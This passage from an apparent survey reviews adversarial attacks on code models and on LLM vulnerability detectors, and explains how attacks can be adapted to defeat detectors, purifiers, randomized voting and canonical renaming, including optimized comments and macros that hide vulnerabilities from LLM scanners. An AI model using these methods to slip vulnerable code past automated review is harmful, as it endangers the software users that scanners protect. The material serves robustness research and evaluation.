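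Even RNNS doesn't use its whole pool of names. It normally accepts a name only if its embedding is close to that of the original name and its length differs by fewer than four characters. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues removed both limits, the success rate rose on all 18 models they tested, by 2 to 18 percentage points. The largest gain was on a CodeBERT model that identifies a program's author, where the rate rose from 73.39% to 91.74% and the number of queries per program fell from 1,030 to 448. Attacks needed fewer queries because harmful names were easier to find. RNNS needs the limits if the threat model allows only similar names, but they just weaken the search if any legal name is allowed.

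### How the attack orders its search

RNNS first decides which variable to rename. It replaces each variable with 16 fixed names in turn and measures how much the model's probabilities vary, then starts with the variable that causes the most variation. In the first round, it tries up to 60 names with embeddings close to the original and keeps the one that lowers confidence in the right answer most. It then uses the change that helped to decide where to look next. If E(name) is the embedding of a name, the next round searches for names near

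E(current name) + d

where d is a smoothed record of the changes that have helped so far:

new d = 0.8 × old d + 0.2 × (E(current name) − E(previous name))

Suppose the embedding has one dimension, and the best name in the first round moved it from 0 to 1. Then d is 0.2, and the second round tries names near 1.2. The attacker gets some of the guidance of a gradient without access to the model's weights, and computing d takes no queries. RNNS runs up to six rounds per variable, so each variable uses at most 16 + 6 × 60 = 376 queries.

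To measure the effect of the search method, Zhang, Ma and colleagues gave two attacks designed for English text the same pool of names as RNNS. One uses particle swarm optimization (PSO), which maintains a group of edited programs and moves each toward the best version found so far. PSO used four to seven times as many queries as RNNS on three CodeBERT models, but its success rate was 6 to 28 points lower. The other attack, LSH, used about half as many queries as RNNS, but its success rate was 43 to 54 points lower. A test can therefore use thousands of queries per program and still be weak if the attack searches poorly.

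Du and colleagues also improved on ALERT's search while using the same kind of edit, renaming, and without making the names less natural. Like ALERT, their BeamAttack gets its names from CodeBERT, but it keeps several promising programs at once instead of one. It starts with the kinds of statement where renaming had been most effective in earlier tests, such as `for` loops in clone detection and `if` statements in vulnerability detection. Over 18 combinations of model, task and dataset, this better search gave a success rate that was on average 21% higher than ALERT's in relative terms, with 12% fewer queries.

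Attackers can also save queries by searching fewer possible edits. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) presents CODA, which compares the program under attack with other programs and uses the differences to guide its edits. This leaves far fewer edits to search than an open list, but it may exclude a harmful edit, which the attack then can't find however many queries it makes.

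### What hardening does to the number of queries

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also counted queries when they attacked the CodeBERT models that Yang and colleagues had hardened with ALERT. Comparing these with undefended CodeBERT models shows what the defense does to the cost of an attack as well as its success rate:

| Task | Attack | Success, undefended | Success, hardened | Queries, undefended | Queries, hardened |
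|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | RNNS | 46.50% | 12.90% | 666 | 958 |
| Clone detection | MHM | 39.66% | 28.17% | 972 | 1,246 |
| Authorship | RNNS | 73.39% | 51.88% | 1,030 | 1,524 |
| Authorship | MHM | 64.70% | 43.26% | 775 | 1,026 |
| Defect detection | RNNS | 69.18% | 95.37% | 588 | 282 |
| Defect detection | MHM | 50.51% | 92.23% | 862 | 284 |

On clone detection and authorship, the hardened models were harder to fool, and attacks needed roughly 30% to 50% more queries per program. On defect detection, both attacks succeeded far more often than before and needed at most half as many queries. The hardened defect detector therefore looks worse than an undefended one, though the two groups trained their models separately.

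RNNS doesn't consistently beat MHM on the hardened models. Its introduction claims an advantage of up to 32.07%, but the largest in the results is 8.62 points, on authorship. On clone detection, RNNS did better than MHM on the undefended model but 15.27 points worse on the hardened one. The pools of names may explain this. ALERT's training programs contain names that suit the context, and RNNS also stays close to the original names, so the fine-tuned model has already learned to handle similar edits. MHM's random names are less like those in the training programs.

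None of these studies plots the success rate against the number of queries for a hardened model. Such a curve would show whether a defense stops an attack or only slows it down. Suppose two hardened models each lose 13% of their correct predictions within 1,000 queries. On one, the curve has been flat since query 300, so more of the same search will probably find little. On the other, the success rate is still rising by one point per 100 queries, and if that continues, it will reach 53% at 5,000 queries.

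An average query count can't replace the curve because it combines successful and failed attacks. Du and colleagues report that MHM averaged 1,884 queries per program against CodeBERT on clone detection and succeeded on 47.13%. If every failed attack used the maximum of 3,000 queries, the successful ones averaged only about 630. That would suggest that most successes came early, but this model was undefended, and gradient masking could delay successes on a defended one.

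These results don't show whether the hardened clone detector's 12.90% under RNNS is close to the most that renaming can achieve or only where RNNS stopped. RNNS stops searching on a variable after six rounds, so a longer search would require raising that limit or restarting. Plotting attack success against queries up to the existing limit would take no extra queries, because a tester only has to record the query at which each attack succeeded.

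Du and colleagues warn that attacks relying on huge numbers of queries may become too expensive against models with paid access. In *Cost-Effective Adversarial Attacks Against Code LLM With Model Attention*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) aim to reduce the cost of attacking large language models for code.

### Changing the structure of the program

Using more kinds of edits doesn't by itself make an attack strong. StyleTransfer, which Du and colleagues assembled from earlier work, swaps `for` and `while` loops, exchanges independent statements, inserts dead code and makes several other structural changes. It randomly generates 500 edited versions of each program. It fooled each of the three models on less than 1% of programs in clone detection and 9% to 26% in vulnerability detection. Du and colleagues suggest that clone detectors have learned to ignore such changes because many clones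 in their training data differ in these ways.

Gao, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, choose their structural edits more deliberately. According to *Security of Language Models for Code*, their attack, DaK, first uses behavior-preserving edits to weaken the features that the model relies on for its prediction, then adds selected features that influence the model. On undefended code2vec, CodeBERT and a graph network, DaK outperformed both DAMP and an earlier attack, Imitator. DAMP only renames variables or adds an unused one, so DaK's larger set of edits may explain part of its lead over DAMP. Imitator also searches over structural edits, so DaK's lead over it is better evidence for DaK's method of choosing edits.

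Gao and colleagues report that their attack is also significantly more effective than earlier ones on defended models. They also developed a theory of adversarial training for this kind of edit, and their version of the training made every model they tested more robust to both earlier attacks and their own. This is encouraging evidence that adversarial training can work against edits other than renaming, but the same group designed both the defense and the strongest attack used to test it.

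GraphCodeAttack (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*) inserts dead code instead of renaming variables. Before attacking, it runs the target model on a collection of programs and looks for syntax-tree fragments that are common in programs the model puts in one class and rare in programs it puts in other classes. It then trains a small decision tree to predict the model's answer from the presence of these fragments in a program.

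To attack a program, GraphCodeAttack deletes each statement in turn to find the one that contributes most to the model's confidence. It then uses the decision tree to choose a fragment that is likely to change the prediction. In one Python example, the important statement is `f = sys.stdin`, and the fragment is an `if` statement with its condition and body left blank. A separate language model fills in the blanks, and the attack keeps the new code from running, for instance by putting `false &&` in front of the condition. If the prediction doesn't change, the attack inserts another fragment, up to a limit of 2,000 queries and 100 seconds.

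Nguyen and colleagues compared GraphCodeAttack, which inserts dead code, with ALERT and CARROT. CARROT can also insert dead code, but they used the version that only renames identifiers at random. Across CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on three tasks, GraphCodeAttack succeeded 58% of the time on average, compared with 44% for both CARROT and ALERT. The 84.1% sometimes quoted as GraphCodeAttack's average is its result for GraphCodeBERT on authorship attribution alone. Since all three attacks had a similar query limit, the gain probably comes mostly from inserting dead code instead of renaming. But on clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, GraphCodeAttack did worse than CARROT, succeeding on 5.3% of programs compared with 10.2%.

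They also tested hardened models, but only by replaying adversarial programs made against the original ones. The table shows how often models fine-tuned on ALERT's programs gave the right answer:

| Hardened model | ALERT's programs | CARROT's programs | GraphCodeAttack's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, authorship | 87.4% | 67.8% | 60.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT, authorship | 96.2% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
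| CodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 88.1% | 53.6% | 57.9% |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 89.0% | 52.4% | 58.2% |
| CodeBERT, clone detection | 91.9% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| GraphCodeBERT, clone detection | 91.0% | 90.3% | 91.4% |

On authorship and vulnerability detection, fine-tuning on ALERT's programs did little to help the models with the other attacks' programs. The hardened models did about as badly on CARROT's programs, which differ from the originals only in their variable names, as on programs with inserted dead code, which they hadn't seen in training. So the unfamiliar dead code can't fully explain the failure, and the fine-tuning didn't protect these models from renaming in general.

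Replay favors the defense, so fresh attacks would probably have been more effective. However, the 2.5% and 2.7% for GraphCodeBERT on authorship call for some caution, because the test set has only 132 programs and a GraphCodeBERT model fine-tuned on CARROT's own programs classified none of CARROT's test programs correctly. This model or its retraining may be unusual.

*HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) combines two searches, one for variable names and one for structural changes such as turning `while (1)` into `for (;;)`. The search for names uses particle swarm optimization (PSO). When one search stops making progress, it continues from the other's best program, so a structural edit can build on a helpful renaming and vice versa.

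Yang, He and colleagues tested HogVul on undefended vulnerability detectors built on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, using three datasets. Its success rate averaged 87.5%, compared with 61.1% for ALERT and 62.2% for DIP, an attack that inserts dead code. Removing either renaming or structural edits lowered HogVul's success rate, so the larger set of edits accounts for part of the gain. The new search method, particle swarm optimization, may also contribute. However, the main evidence for choosing it is that its candidate programs cluster more tightly than those of other methods, which doesn't directly show that it raises the success rate.

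A fairer baseline would be to run both ALERT and DIP on every program and count a success if either works. If their successes were independent, the combination would succeed on about 86% of programs, nearly as many as HogVul. The true figure is probably lower, because some programs are easy for both attacks. Still, HogVul's advantage over the combination is likely to be smaller than its 25-point lead over either attack alone.

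The three studies also report different success rates for the older attacks. On Devign, the usual dataset for defect detection, ALERT succeeded against CodeBERT 78.35% of the time in the HogVul study but 52.29% of the time in the RNNS study. Comparing the success rates of HogVul and RNNS across the two papers would therefore reveal little about which attack is better. HogVul's published comparisons also don't show whether a hardened model would withstand it.

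### Do unnatural edits count?

A common objection to strong attacks is that they succeed by producing programs no programmer would write, and the results of Du and colleagues give this some support. The two attacks with the highest success rates, MHM and WIR-Random, changed the most names and produced the programs least similar to the originals. ALERT's programs were the most natural on three of the four measures. However, the measures were all automatic, such as the number of changed tokens and the similarity of CodeBERT's own representations, and no people judged the programs.

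High success doesn't always require more noticeable changes. RNNS replaced an average of 3.6 variables per successful attack, compared with 5.4 for MHM and 6.0 for ALERT. In one Java program with variables called `a` and `b`, RNNS fooled the model by renaming `b` to `h`, while MHM renamed nearly every variable, one of them to `number_array`. BeamAttack also changed a smaller share of names than ALERT while succeeding more often.

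Invalid programs are a more serious problem than unnatural ones, since they shouldn't count as successes. GraphCodeAttack checks its edited programs with a parser, which can detect a missing bracket but not an undeclared variable. In C or Java, a program that uses an undeclared variable won't compile, even if the line would never run. Some of GraphCodeAttack's successes may be invalid, and compiling the edited programs would show how many.

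Whether a valid but strange-looking program counts as a successful attack depends on what the defender claimed. A defender who claims robustness to renaming can't dismiss an attack because the new name was ugly, since the claim covered all legal names. Strangeness matters more when assessing practical risk, because someone trying to get malicious code past a human reviewer has good reason to avoid suspicious names or large blocks of dead code. In the vulnerability experiments, GraphCodeAttack's additions to the programs that fooled CodeBERT averaged 57% of the original length, which a reviewer would probably notice. But if software scans thousands of files and nobody reads most of them, the attacker has much less reason to make the code look natural.

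A defender who only wants to cover natural edits can say so in advance, preferably with a rule that testers can apply automatically, such as RNNS's limits on the similarity and length of names. This choice can matter a lot, since the hardened clone detector lost more than twice as many correct predictions to MHM as to RNNS, which stayed within those limits. The RNNS figure is relevant to a claim about similar names, but a defender who makes a claim about all renaming has to account for at least the MHM figure.

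## How must an attack change to test each kind of defense?

More queries and more kinds of edit strengthen an attack against any code model, but an adaptive attack must also account for how a particular defense works, usually by changing the search objective. MHM and ALERT search for edits that lower a model's confidence in the right answer. Such edits move an undefended model toward a wrong answer, but a defense may respond to them by raising an alarm, refusing to answer, or replacing the names the attack introduced before the model reads the program.

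The table lists five kinds of defense and how an attack must change to test each one. These changes follow from how the defenses work, and for most of them, nobody appears to have published a test on code models.

| Defense | Why an unchanged attack fails | What the attacker should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The detector flags the edited program | An edit that misleads the model and passes the detector |
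| Abstention | The model declines to answer | A confident wrong answer |
| Purification | The purifier replaces the new names | An edit that still misleads the model after purification |
| Random renaming and voting | Random changes spoil the new names in most copies | An edit that misleads the model on most copies |
| Canonical renaming | The model gets the same input whatever the names | Edits other than renaming |

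### Detecting suspicious programs

The name filter of Yefet and colleagues measures how far each variable's embedding is from the average embedding of the program's other names and literals (fixed values such as numbers and strings). If the farthest variable's distance is above 2.7, the filter replaces that variable's name with the "unknown" symbol. DAMP chooses names only for their effect on code2vec, so the filter often masks the name it chooses.

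An attacker who knows this rule can keep DAMP's gradient scores, discard the names that the filter would mask and choose the best remaining one. The attacker must compute a distance for each candidate but doesn't need a gradient through the filter. Since the filter masks at most one variable, even a name beyond the threshold escapes masking if another variable is farther out. An attacker with two renames could use one to give an unimportant variable an extremely odd name, so that the filter masks that variable instead.

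Nobody seems to have run this attack, but the targeted results of Yefet and colleagues suggest that it would often work. The filter raised robustness from 10.39% to 99.98% when DAMP tried to make code2vec predict "mergeFrom", but only from 55.65% to 60.27% when the target was "load". DAMP therefore still succeeded on about 40% of programs for "load", without trying to avoid the filter. Names that pass the filter and mislead the model are probably common for some targets, but it is unknown how many an adapted search would find for the others.

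Bui (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, proposes a detector that judges the whole program. It computes a score called energy from the model's logits l:

E(x) = −T · log( the sum of exp(l_i / T) over all classes i )

T is a temperature, as in the softmax function. Training also uses a second collection of unrelated code, and it lowers the energy of familiar programs and raises the energy of unrelated ones. A program with high energy then counts as unfamiliar.

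Energy is low whenever any logit is large, including the logit of a wrong class. Suppose a model gives the right class a logit of 10 and a wrong class 2, with T = 1, so the energy is about −10. One edit lowers the right logit to 1, and another raises the wrong logit to 11. Both produce a wrong answer, but the first gives an energy of −2.3 and the second −11.3. A detector that flags anything above −5 would catch the first and miss the second. The attacker should therefore choose a wrong class and raise its logit, much as Tramèr and colleagues did when they broke the image defense that uses one detector per class. Bui tests robustness by applying several behavior-preserving transformations and counting changed predictions. The transformations aren't chosen to lower energy, so the results are little evidence of robustness against an attacker who lowers it deliberately.

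Florian Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is, in one sense, not much easier than classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. His result applies to any measure of distance, including the number of renamed variables.

Suppose a model with a detector withstands k renames, meaning that it answers correctly and raises no alarm on the original program, and either answers correctly or raises an alarm on any version with up to k renames. Tramèr's construction turns this into a classifier that never raises alarms and withstands k/2 renames. Given a program, the classifier tries every version within k/2 renames until it finds one that raises no alarm, then returns the model's answer for that version. If the attacker made at most k/2 renames, the original program is among the versions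 tried, so the search always succeeds. The version it finds is at most k renames from the original and raises no alarm, so the model's answer is correct.

A claim of strong detection therefore implies a claim of strong classification, so anyone who doubts the classification claim should also doubt the detection claim. But the theorem doesn't help with single renames like those of DAMP, because it guarantees classification against only half as many renames as detection, and half of one rounds down to zero. It also concerns the best possible attack, so catching most of the programs that an unmodified attack produces implies nothing about classification.

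The other limit is speed, because the constructed classifier has to search through every nearby version of the input. A fast detector might therefore exist where no fast classifier does. This search is infeasible for images, but it may be feasible for code when only a few changes are allowed. For example, a function with three names and 1,000 candidate replacements for each has about 3,000 versions with one rename. At 300 runs a second, a model could classify them all in ten seconds. Someone who claims that a detector withstands two renames could build the classifier from it and check whether that classifier withstands one.

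### Letting the model decline to answer

In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) trained models to predict types in JavaScript and TypeScript, such as whether a variable holds a string or a number. Their models have an extra label, "abstain", and predict a type only if the type labels together receive enough probability. An attack succeeds only if the model predicts a wrong type instead of abstaining.

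Suppose a model gives the right type a probability of 80%, a wrong type 5%, and abstention 15%, and answers whenever abstention is below 50%. One rename changes these probabilities to 10%, 10% and 80%, and another changes them to 40%, 45% and 15%. MHM and ALERT would select the first rename because it lowers the right type's probability more, but the model would then abstain. The second rename makes the model answer with the wrong type. An adapted attack would try to raise the probability of each wrong type in turn while keeping abstention below 50%.

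Bielik and Vechev count successes correctly, but no such objective guides their search. They draw a random rate, edit each place in the program with that probability, and check the answer. If a place allows several edits, they choose one at random. The rate comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Taken literally, this means about 40% of the draws are negative and would edit nothing. For each prediction, they try 1,000 sets of renames and 300 sets that also change the program's structure, compared with 20 sets in training.

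Bielik and Vechev sample edits at random, without keeping a helpful edit and building on it, though they call their search greedy. A later criticism of their work is that the search is greedy and covers a small space of edits. The complaint about the small space is only partly fair, because they rename variables and object fields, add parameters and dead code, and wrap expressions in conditionals. They also allow edits that change what the program does but not its types, such as replacing 2 with 7. But they acknowledge that their list is far from exhaustive.

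The random search is the more serious weakness. If one set of edits in 10,000 fools the model, 1,300 tries will find such a set only about 12% of the time. Bielik and Vechev represent each program as a graph and remove the connections that a prediction doesn't need. Their attack accounts for this part of the defense by editing only places that can still affect the prediction. Nobody appears to have attacked their models with a search guided by probabilities or gradients.

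Their most cautious model, a transformer that works on program graphs, scored 99.98% for robustness. That figure counts abstentions as successes, and the model abstained on about 70% of predictions before any attack. It answered 29.3% correctly, and nine tenths of those answers, or about 26% of all predictions, stayed correct under every edit tried. An attacker who only wants to stop the model from answering succeeded on the remaining tenth of the correct answers, so a tester should report forced abstentions as well as errors.

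A tester also has to attack programs on which the model already abstains. The usual attack success rate leaves them out because it counts only programs the model originally got right. Bielik and Vechev included them, and these programs produced nearly all the errors for a second model, a gated graph network. Edits caused a wrong answer on 1.46% of the predictions where this model had abstained and 0.06% of those it had got right.

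Some of the robustness remained when models could not abstain. Bielik and Vechev also trained versions that always answer, using the cautious models' predictions as extra input. The gated graph network gave the right type under every edit tried for 67.0% of predictions, compared with 52.1% after ordinary training and 57.9% after adversarial training alone. Its ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 86.7% to 87.7%. The robustness gain is substantial, but it was measured with one random search, and a guided search might reduce it.

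### Cleaning up the names

Some defenses try to repair a suspicious program before the code model reads it. Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) base *Evaluate-and-Purify* on the observation that most adversarial names look odd. They asked GPT-4 to rate the naturalness of programs from four renaming attacks on a scale from 1 to 5. MHM's programs averaged 1.16, ALERT's 1.94 and BeamAttack's 2.33.

EP-Shield is a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to detect attacks by scoring a program's naturalness and to purify the program by giving badly named identifiers more sensible names. In one example, an attack renamed the method `float4` to `f256`, and the code model's summary mentioned an "F256 value". EP-Shield changed the name to `calculateFloat`, and the summary went back to describing a float.

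On CodeBERT, EP-Shield defeated 98.81% of the adversarial programs for clone detection, 95.93% for vulnerability detection and 91.08% for summarization. But Mu and colleagues had made these programs by attacking the code models without EP-Shield. They used half of the purification data to train EP-Shield and the rest to test it. The test therefore replayed an earlier attack, whose search did not favor names that would survive purification.

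To test the defense properly, an attacker has to treat the purifier and the code model as one system. If P is the purifier, x′ is the edited program, and C is the model's confidence in the right answer, the search should try to lower C(P(x′)) rather than C(x′). An attack like ALERT can do this without knowing how the purifier works, because it only needs to submit a program and see the final confidence. Mu and colleagues report no such attack.

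ALERT makes more than 2,000 queries per program on clone detection, and programs average about 300 tokens, so the paper estimates that using GPT-4 as the purifier would cost about $18 per program. The paper gives this as a reason to prefer EP-Shield, which runs locally. Because EP-Shield has no per-query fee, an evaluator could also afford to run the full test against it. The evaluator could save time by first searching without the purifier, then starting the full search from the programs that came closest to succeeding.

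A white-box attack needs another change, because gradients can't pass through the purifier's rewriting. An evaluator could purify the program, compute the gradient at the purified version, and use that gradient to choose a new name in the unpurified program. Athalye and colleagues used a similar method to attack thermometer encoding. The method should work best for names that the purifier usually leaves unchanged.

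Such names probably exist. A purifier that looks for odd names would probably leave a natural but misleading one unchanged, like `queue` for `buffer` in the example from Yang and colleagues. GPT-4 gave a score of 3 or higher to 47% of the programs BeamAttack used successfully against PLBART, another pre-trained code model, on summarization. Mu and colleagues suggest flagging programs that score 2 or lower, which would miss these even though BeamAttack wasn't designed to avoid detection. GPT-4 could also compare each program with the original, which a detector in use could not do.

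Flagging programs that score 3 or lower would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms. On ordinary programs, EP-Shield's false alarm rate was between 3.91% and 9.47% at a threshold of 2, and between 7.29% and 16.76% at a threshold of 3. Mu and colleagues don't report how often purifying an ordinary program changes the code model's answer, which would be another drawback of the defense.

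On vulnerability detection, EP-Shield still defeated between 87.32% and 99.50% of the programs produced by RNNS, an attack it hadn't seen in training. This is good evidence that it learned more than the patterns of the four attacks it was trained on. On authorship attribution, a task that was also new to it, its success rate fell to between 68.97% and 76.92%. One plausible reason is that an author's choice of names is evidence of who wrote the program, and purification removes some of that evidence.

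### Random renaming and a vote

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code Understanding* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents ENBECOME, a defense that needs no retraining. It makes 100 copies of each program and randomly changes characters in about 90% of the identifiers in each copy. For example, `env` may become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`. The code model classifies every copy, and ENBECOME returns the most common answer.

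The idea is that an adversarial name works only if it is exactly right, so a few random characters will usually spoil it. The results on CodeBERT fit this well. The table gives the share of adversarial programs that the model got wrong on defect detection:

| Attack | No defense | SPACE | ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 36.12% | 23.40% | 8.80% |
| ALERT | 46.80% | 29.85% | 8.74% |
| CODA | 44.39% | 28.64% | 11.70% |
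| Average | 42.43% | 27.29% | 9.74% |

Ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 61.86% to 62.15%. On clone detection, the average attack success rate fell from 21.51% to 1.33%. The defense also helped other models, though less. ALERT's success rate on defect detection fell from 79.11% to 25.46% for GraphCodeBERT and from 86.54% to 30.04% for StarCoder, a large language model for code. The StarCoder result means little because the model's ordinary accuracy was about 50% on a task with two possible answers.

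Han and colleagues don't report an adaptive attack, and at least some of their tests must have replayed stored programs instead of rerunning the attack. In one test, they defended 1,000 programs against ALERT using 10,000 copies of each. ALERT needs about 1,000 queries per program, so rerunning it on the programs that CodeBERT gets right would take roughly seven billion model runs, or nearly nine months at 300 runs a second. The attack in the main table may also be a replay. If so, the names in it only had to fool CodeBERT once, with every character in place.

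An attacker who knows about the voting should look for names that keep working when their characters change. This means replacing the confidence C(x′) in the search with its average over random copies:

average confidence = ( C(s₁(x′)) + … + C(s_m(x′)) ) / m

Here s₁ to s_m are m random sets of character changes like those ENBECOME makes. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients in the same way to break the image defense that uses random resizing. A white-box attacker on code can average the gradients for each candidate name, and a black-box attacker can average the confidences.

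The attacker doesn't need all 100 copies at every step. If the model is right on 90% of copies, the attacker can estimate that share from 20 copies with a standard error of about 7 points. That is precise enough to detect a name that lowers the share to 60%, but not one that lowers it to 88%. Averaging confidences gives a finer signal than counting votes. If the confidences are saturated, the attacker can average logits instead. Using the same random choices to compare two names also helps, because the difference then comes mostly from the names.

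With 20 copies per query, an attack of 1,080 queries needs 21,600 model runs per program. Attacking the roughly 1,740 test functions that CodeBERT classifies correctly would take about 35 hours at 300 runs a second, which an academic lab can easily manage. The tester should then check each successful program with the full vote.

Because the vote is random, a tester also has to define what counts as a successful attack. Suppose the model still gives the right answer on 55% of an edited program's copies. A vote over 100 copies will be wrong about 13% of the time, and an attacker who submits the program ten times has about a 76% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Someone testing a public service should count repeated submissions. For a scanner that checks each program once, the chance of a wrong vote is the better measure, and counting any single wrong vote as success would exaggerate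 the attack's strength.

The averaging attack will probably succeed more than 9.74% of the time, because it searches for the names that the defense handles worst. How much more often is unknown. Random character changes may remove most of the harmful names and leave only a few for a better search to find. The defense would then keep much of its measured gain.

### What ENBECOME's certificate covers

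Han and colleagues also offer a certificate meant to guarantee that no attack works if it changes at most r identifiers. The average certified radius r is 2.39 out of 8.20 identifiers on clone detection and 1.63 out of 6.55 on defect detection. If this guarantee is sound, it also holds against adaptive attacks, so an evaluator doesn't need to try them within the radius.

The argument goes as follows. Each copy leaves u of the program's h identifiers unaltered and hides the others. If an attacker has changed r identifiers, the copy may happen to hide all of them, and then it looks exactly like a copy of the original program. The probability that at least one changed identifier remains visible is

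β = 1 − C(h − r, u) / C(h, u)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The attack can affect the vote only through copies where a changed identifier is visible. Han and colleagues estimate a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the share of copies that the model gets right. They certify the program if L − β · U is above one half.

For example, a program might have eight identifiers, one of which stays unaltered in each copy. If the model gets all 100 copies right, L is about 0.93 at their confidence level of 99.9%, and U is almost 1. An attacker who changes three identifiers has a 3/8 chance of hitting the unaltered one, and 0.93 − 0.375 is about 0.56, so the program is certified for three changes. With four changes, the result is 0.43, which is too low to certify.

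This proof does not appear to fully match the defense. It assumes that altering an identifier hides it completely, as a mask would, but ENBECOME changes only some of the characters. If an attacker renames `env` to `size`, a random copy might contain `siQze`, while a copy of the original might contain `enQv`. Because these differ, the attacker's choice can still influence the model through names that the proof treats as hidden. Changing more characters would reduce this influence, but the length of the altered name could still depend on the attacker's choice.

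The proof also multiplies the probability of a right answer by β as if the two events were independent, which they need not be. Using L − β instead of L − β · U avoids this assumption. The difference is small when the model gets nearly every copy right, so this problem matters less than the hidden names.

Neither point shows that an attack within the certified radius exists. An evaluator could look for one by running the averaging attack with at most r changed identifiers. If the attack flips the vote more often than the stated confidence allows, the certificate is wrong. Han and colleagues could close the main gap by replacing each altered identifier with a mask or a random name that doesn't depend on the old one. They would then have to measure accuracy again, because the model would lose most of the information in the names.

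Even a sound certificate would not cover most of the results in the table. In the tests by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, the attack that renamed the fewest variables still renamed 3.6 on average, while the average certified radius on defect detection was 1.63. The evidence for ENBECOME against attacks of that size therefore comes from testing.

### Giving every program the same names

Canonical renaming replaces every variable name with a standard one before the model reads the program. For example, the defense of Yefet and colleagues replaces every name with the same "unknown" symbol. If c(x) is the program after this step, then c(x′) = c(x) for every renamed version x′, so no renaming attack can succeed, however good its search.

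The model gains this robustness but loses some accuracy. On functions that code2vec originally named correctly, masking the variables lowered F1 from 100 to 79.98. A new model trained on masked programs recovered about half of the loss, with an F1 of 90.40.

The guarantee depends on the renaming step covering every name the attacker may change. If the step standardizes only local variables, an attacker can still rename object fields or helper functions, if the threat model allows it. In C, macros may also hide names from a simple parser. Renaming attacks are therefore worth running to check the implementation, since any success reveals a name the step missed.

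Apart from that check, the test has to use edits that the step doesn't normalize, such as inserting dead code, reordering independent statements or rewriting loops. A model that can't use names has to rely more on structure, so these edits may fool it more easily than an ordinary model.

Some versions of canonical renaming could make structural edits more powerful. If the defense numbers variables in order of appearance, as `v1`, `v2` and so on, an attacker can change most of the names by declaring one unused variable near the top of a function, because every later variable's number goes up by one. Using one symbol for all variables avoids this, but then the model can't tell the variables apart.

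Yefet and colleagues also report that masking names gives 100% robustness when DAMP inserts an unused variable. But DAMP always put the declaration at the end of the function and searched only over its name, which the defense masks. An adapted attack would vary the type, position and number of the declarations, or insert whole statements as GraphCodeAttack does. Removing unused variables first would stop the simplest of these edits, but no program can recognize all dead code, because whether a line can ever run is undecidable in general. Nobody seems to have measured how well a model with canonical names withstands a search over such edits.

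## Do defenses of large language models for code hold against attacks aimed at them?

Large language models now do many of the tasks that CodeBERT and similar models were trained for. Some companies use them to scan new code for vulnerabilities and block any code the models flag. Others use them to write code, and researchers have tried to make that code more secure. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 attack these systems, but only two rebuild the attack against a defended model, and both defended models are small by current standards.

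### Hiding a vulnerability from a detector

Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, start with 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. The attacker tries to make the detector label a flagged function safe without removing the vulnerability. The attacker may rename a variable or add a comment, an unused macro (a named abbreviation in C), a block that the compiler skips, or a branch that never runs.

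Each edit contains a short string of characters that a gradient search chooses to make the model more likely to answer "safe". The search uses only ten functions, and the attacker then puts the same string into all the others. On one model, a comment with an optimized string hid 91.5% of the vulnerabilities the model had found, compared with 13.2% for a comment with random text of the same length.

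Sun and colleagues measured "complete resistance", the share of correctly flagged functions that the detector still flags under each of the five edits. They tested transferred attacks, which use strings optimized on a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and target-optimized attacks, which optimize the strings on the detector itself.

| Detector | Flags vulnerable code | Flags safe code | Resistance, transferred | Resistance, target-optimized |
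|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 31.04% | 16.8% | 0.32% | 0.13% |
| CodeAstra | 69.08% | 70.0% | 5.00% | 0.12% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.04% | Not reported | 12.28% | 9.61% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42% | 11.0% | 0.62% | Renaming only |
| GPT-4o | 46.00% | 36.2% | 13.00% | Not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62% | 54.4% | 55.96% | Not tested |

CodeAstra, a 7-billion-parameter model built for finding vulnerabilities, correctly flagged 3,454 functions. It still flagged about 173 of them when attacked with transferred strings, but only four when attacked with strings optimized on CodeAstra itself. However, CodeAstra flags safe functions as often as vulnerable ones, so it offered little protection even before the attack, and its results are mainly evidence of how much a transferred attack can miss.

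The higher scores may also partly reflect false alarms, because a detector that calls most code vulnerable is harder to push toward "safe", whether or not it understands the code. StarCoder2 flagged nearly every vulnerable function, but without its false alarm rate we can't tell whether it would flag nearly every safe function too.

### Transferred and target-optimized attacks

The success rates for each kind of edit show why optimizing on the target changed CodeAstra's score so much more than StarCoder2's:

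| Edit | CodeAstra, transferred | CodeAstra, optimized | StarCoder2, transferred | StarCoder2, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 4.72% | 85.41% | 1.31% | 16.27% |
| Comment | 78.60% | 63.06% | 4.00% | 69.59% |
| Skipped block | 42.59% | 16.62% | 0.18% | 5.45% |
| Unused macro | 75.48% | 98.87% | 86.83% | 85.25% |
| Dead branch | 72.12% | 97.51% | 1.58% | 32.86% |

Under transfer attacks, StarCoder2 had one serious weakness, the unused macro. Optimized attacks revealed others, especially comments, but these mostly worked on functions the macro had already hidden. If the five edits had succeeded independently, only about 2.4% of functions would have withstood all five, but 9.61% did. So there seems to be a group of functions that StarCoder2 flags whatever the attacker adds.

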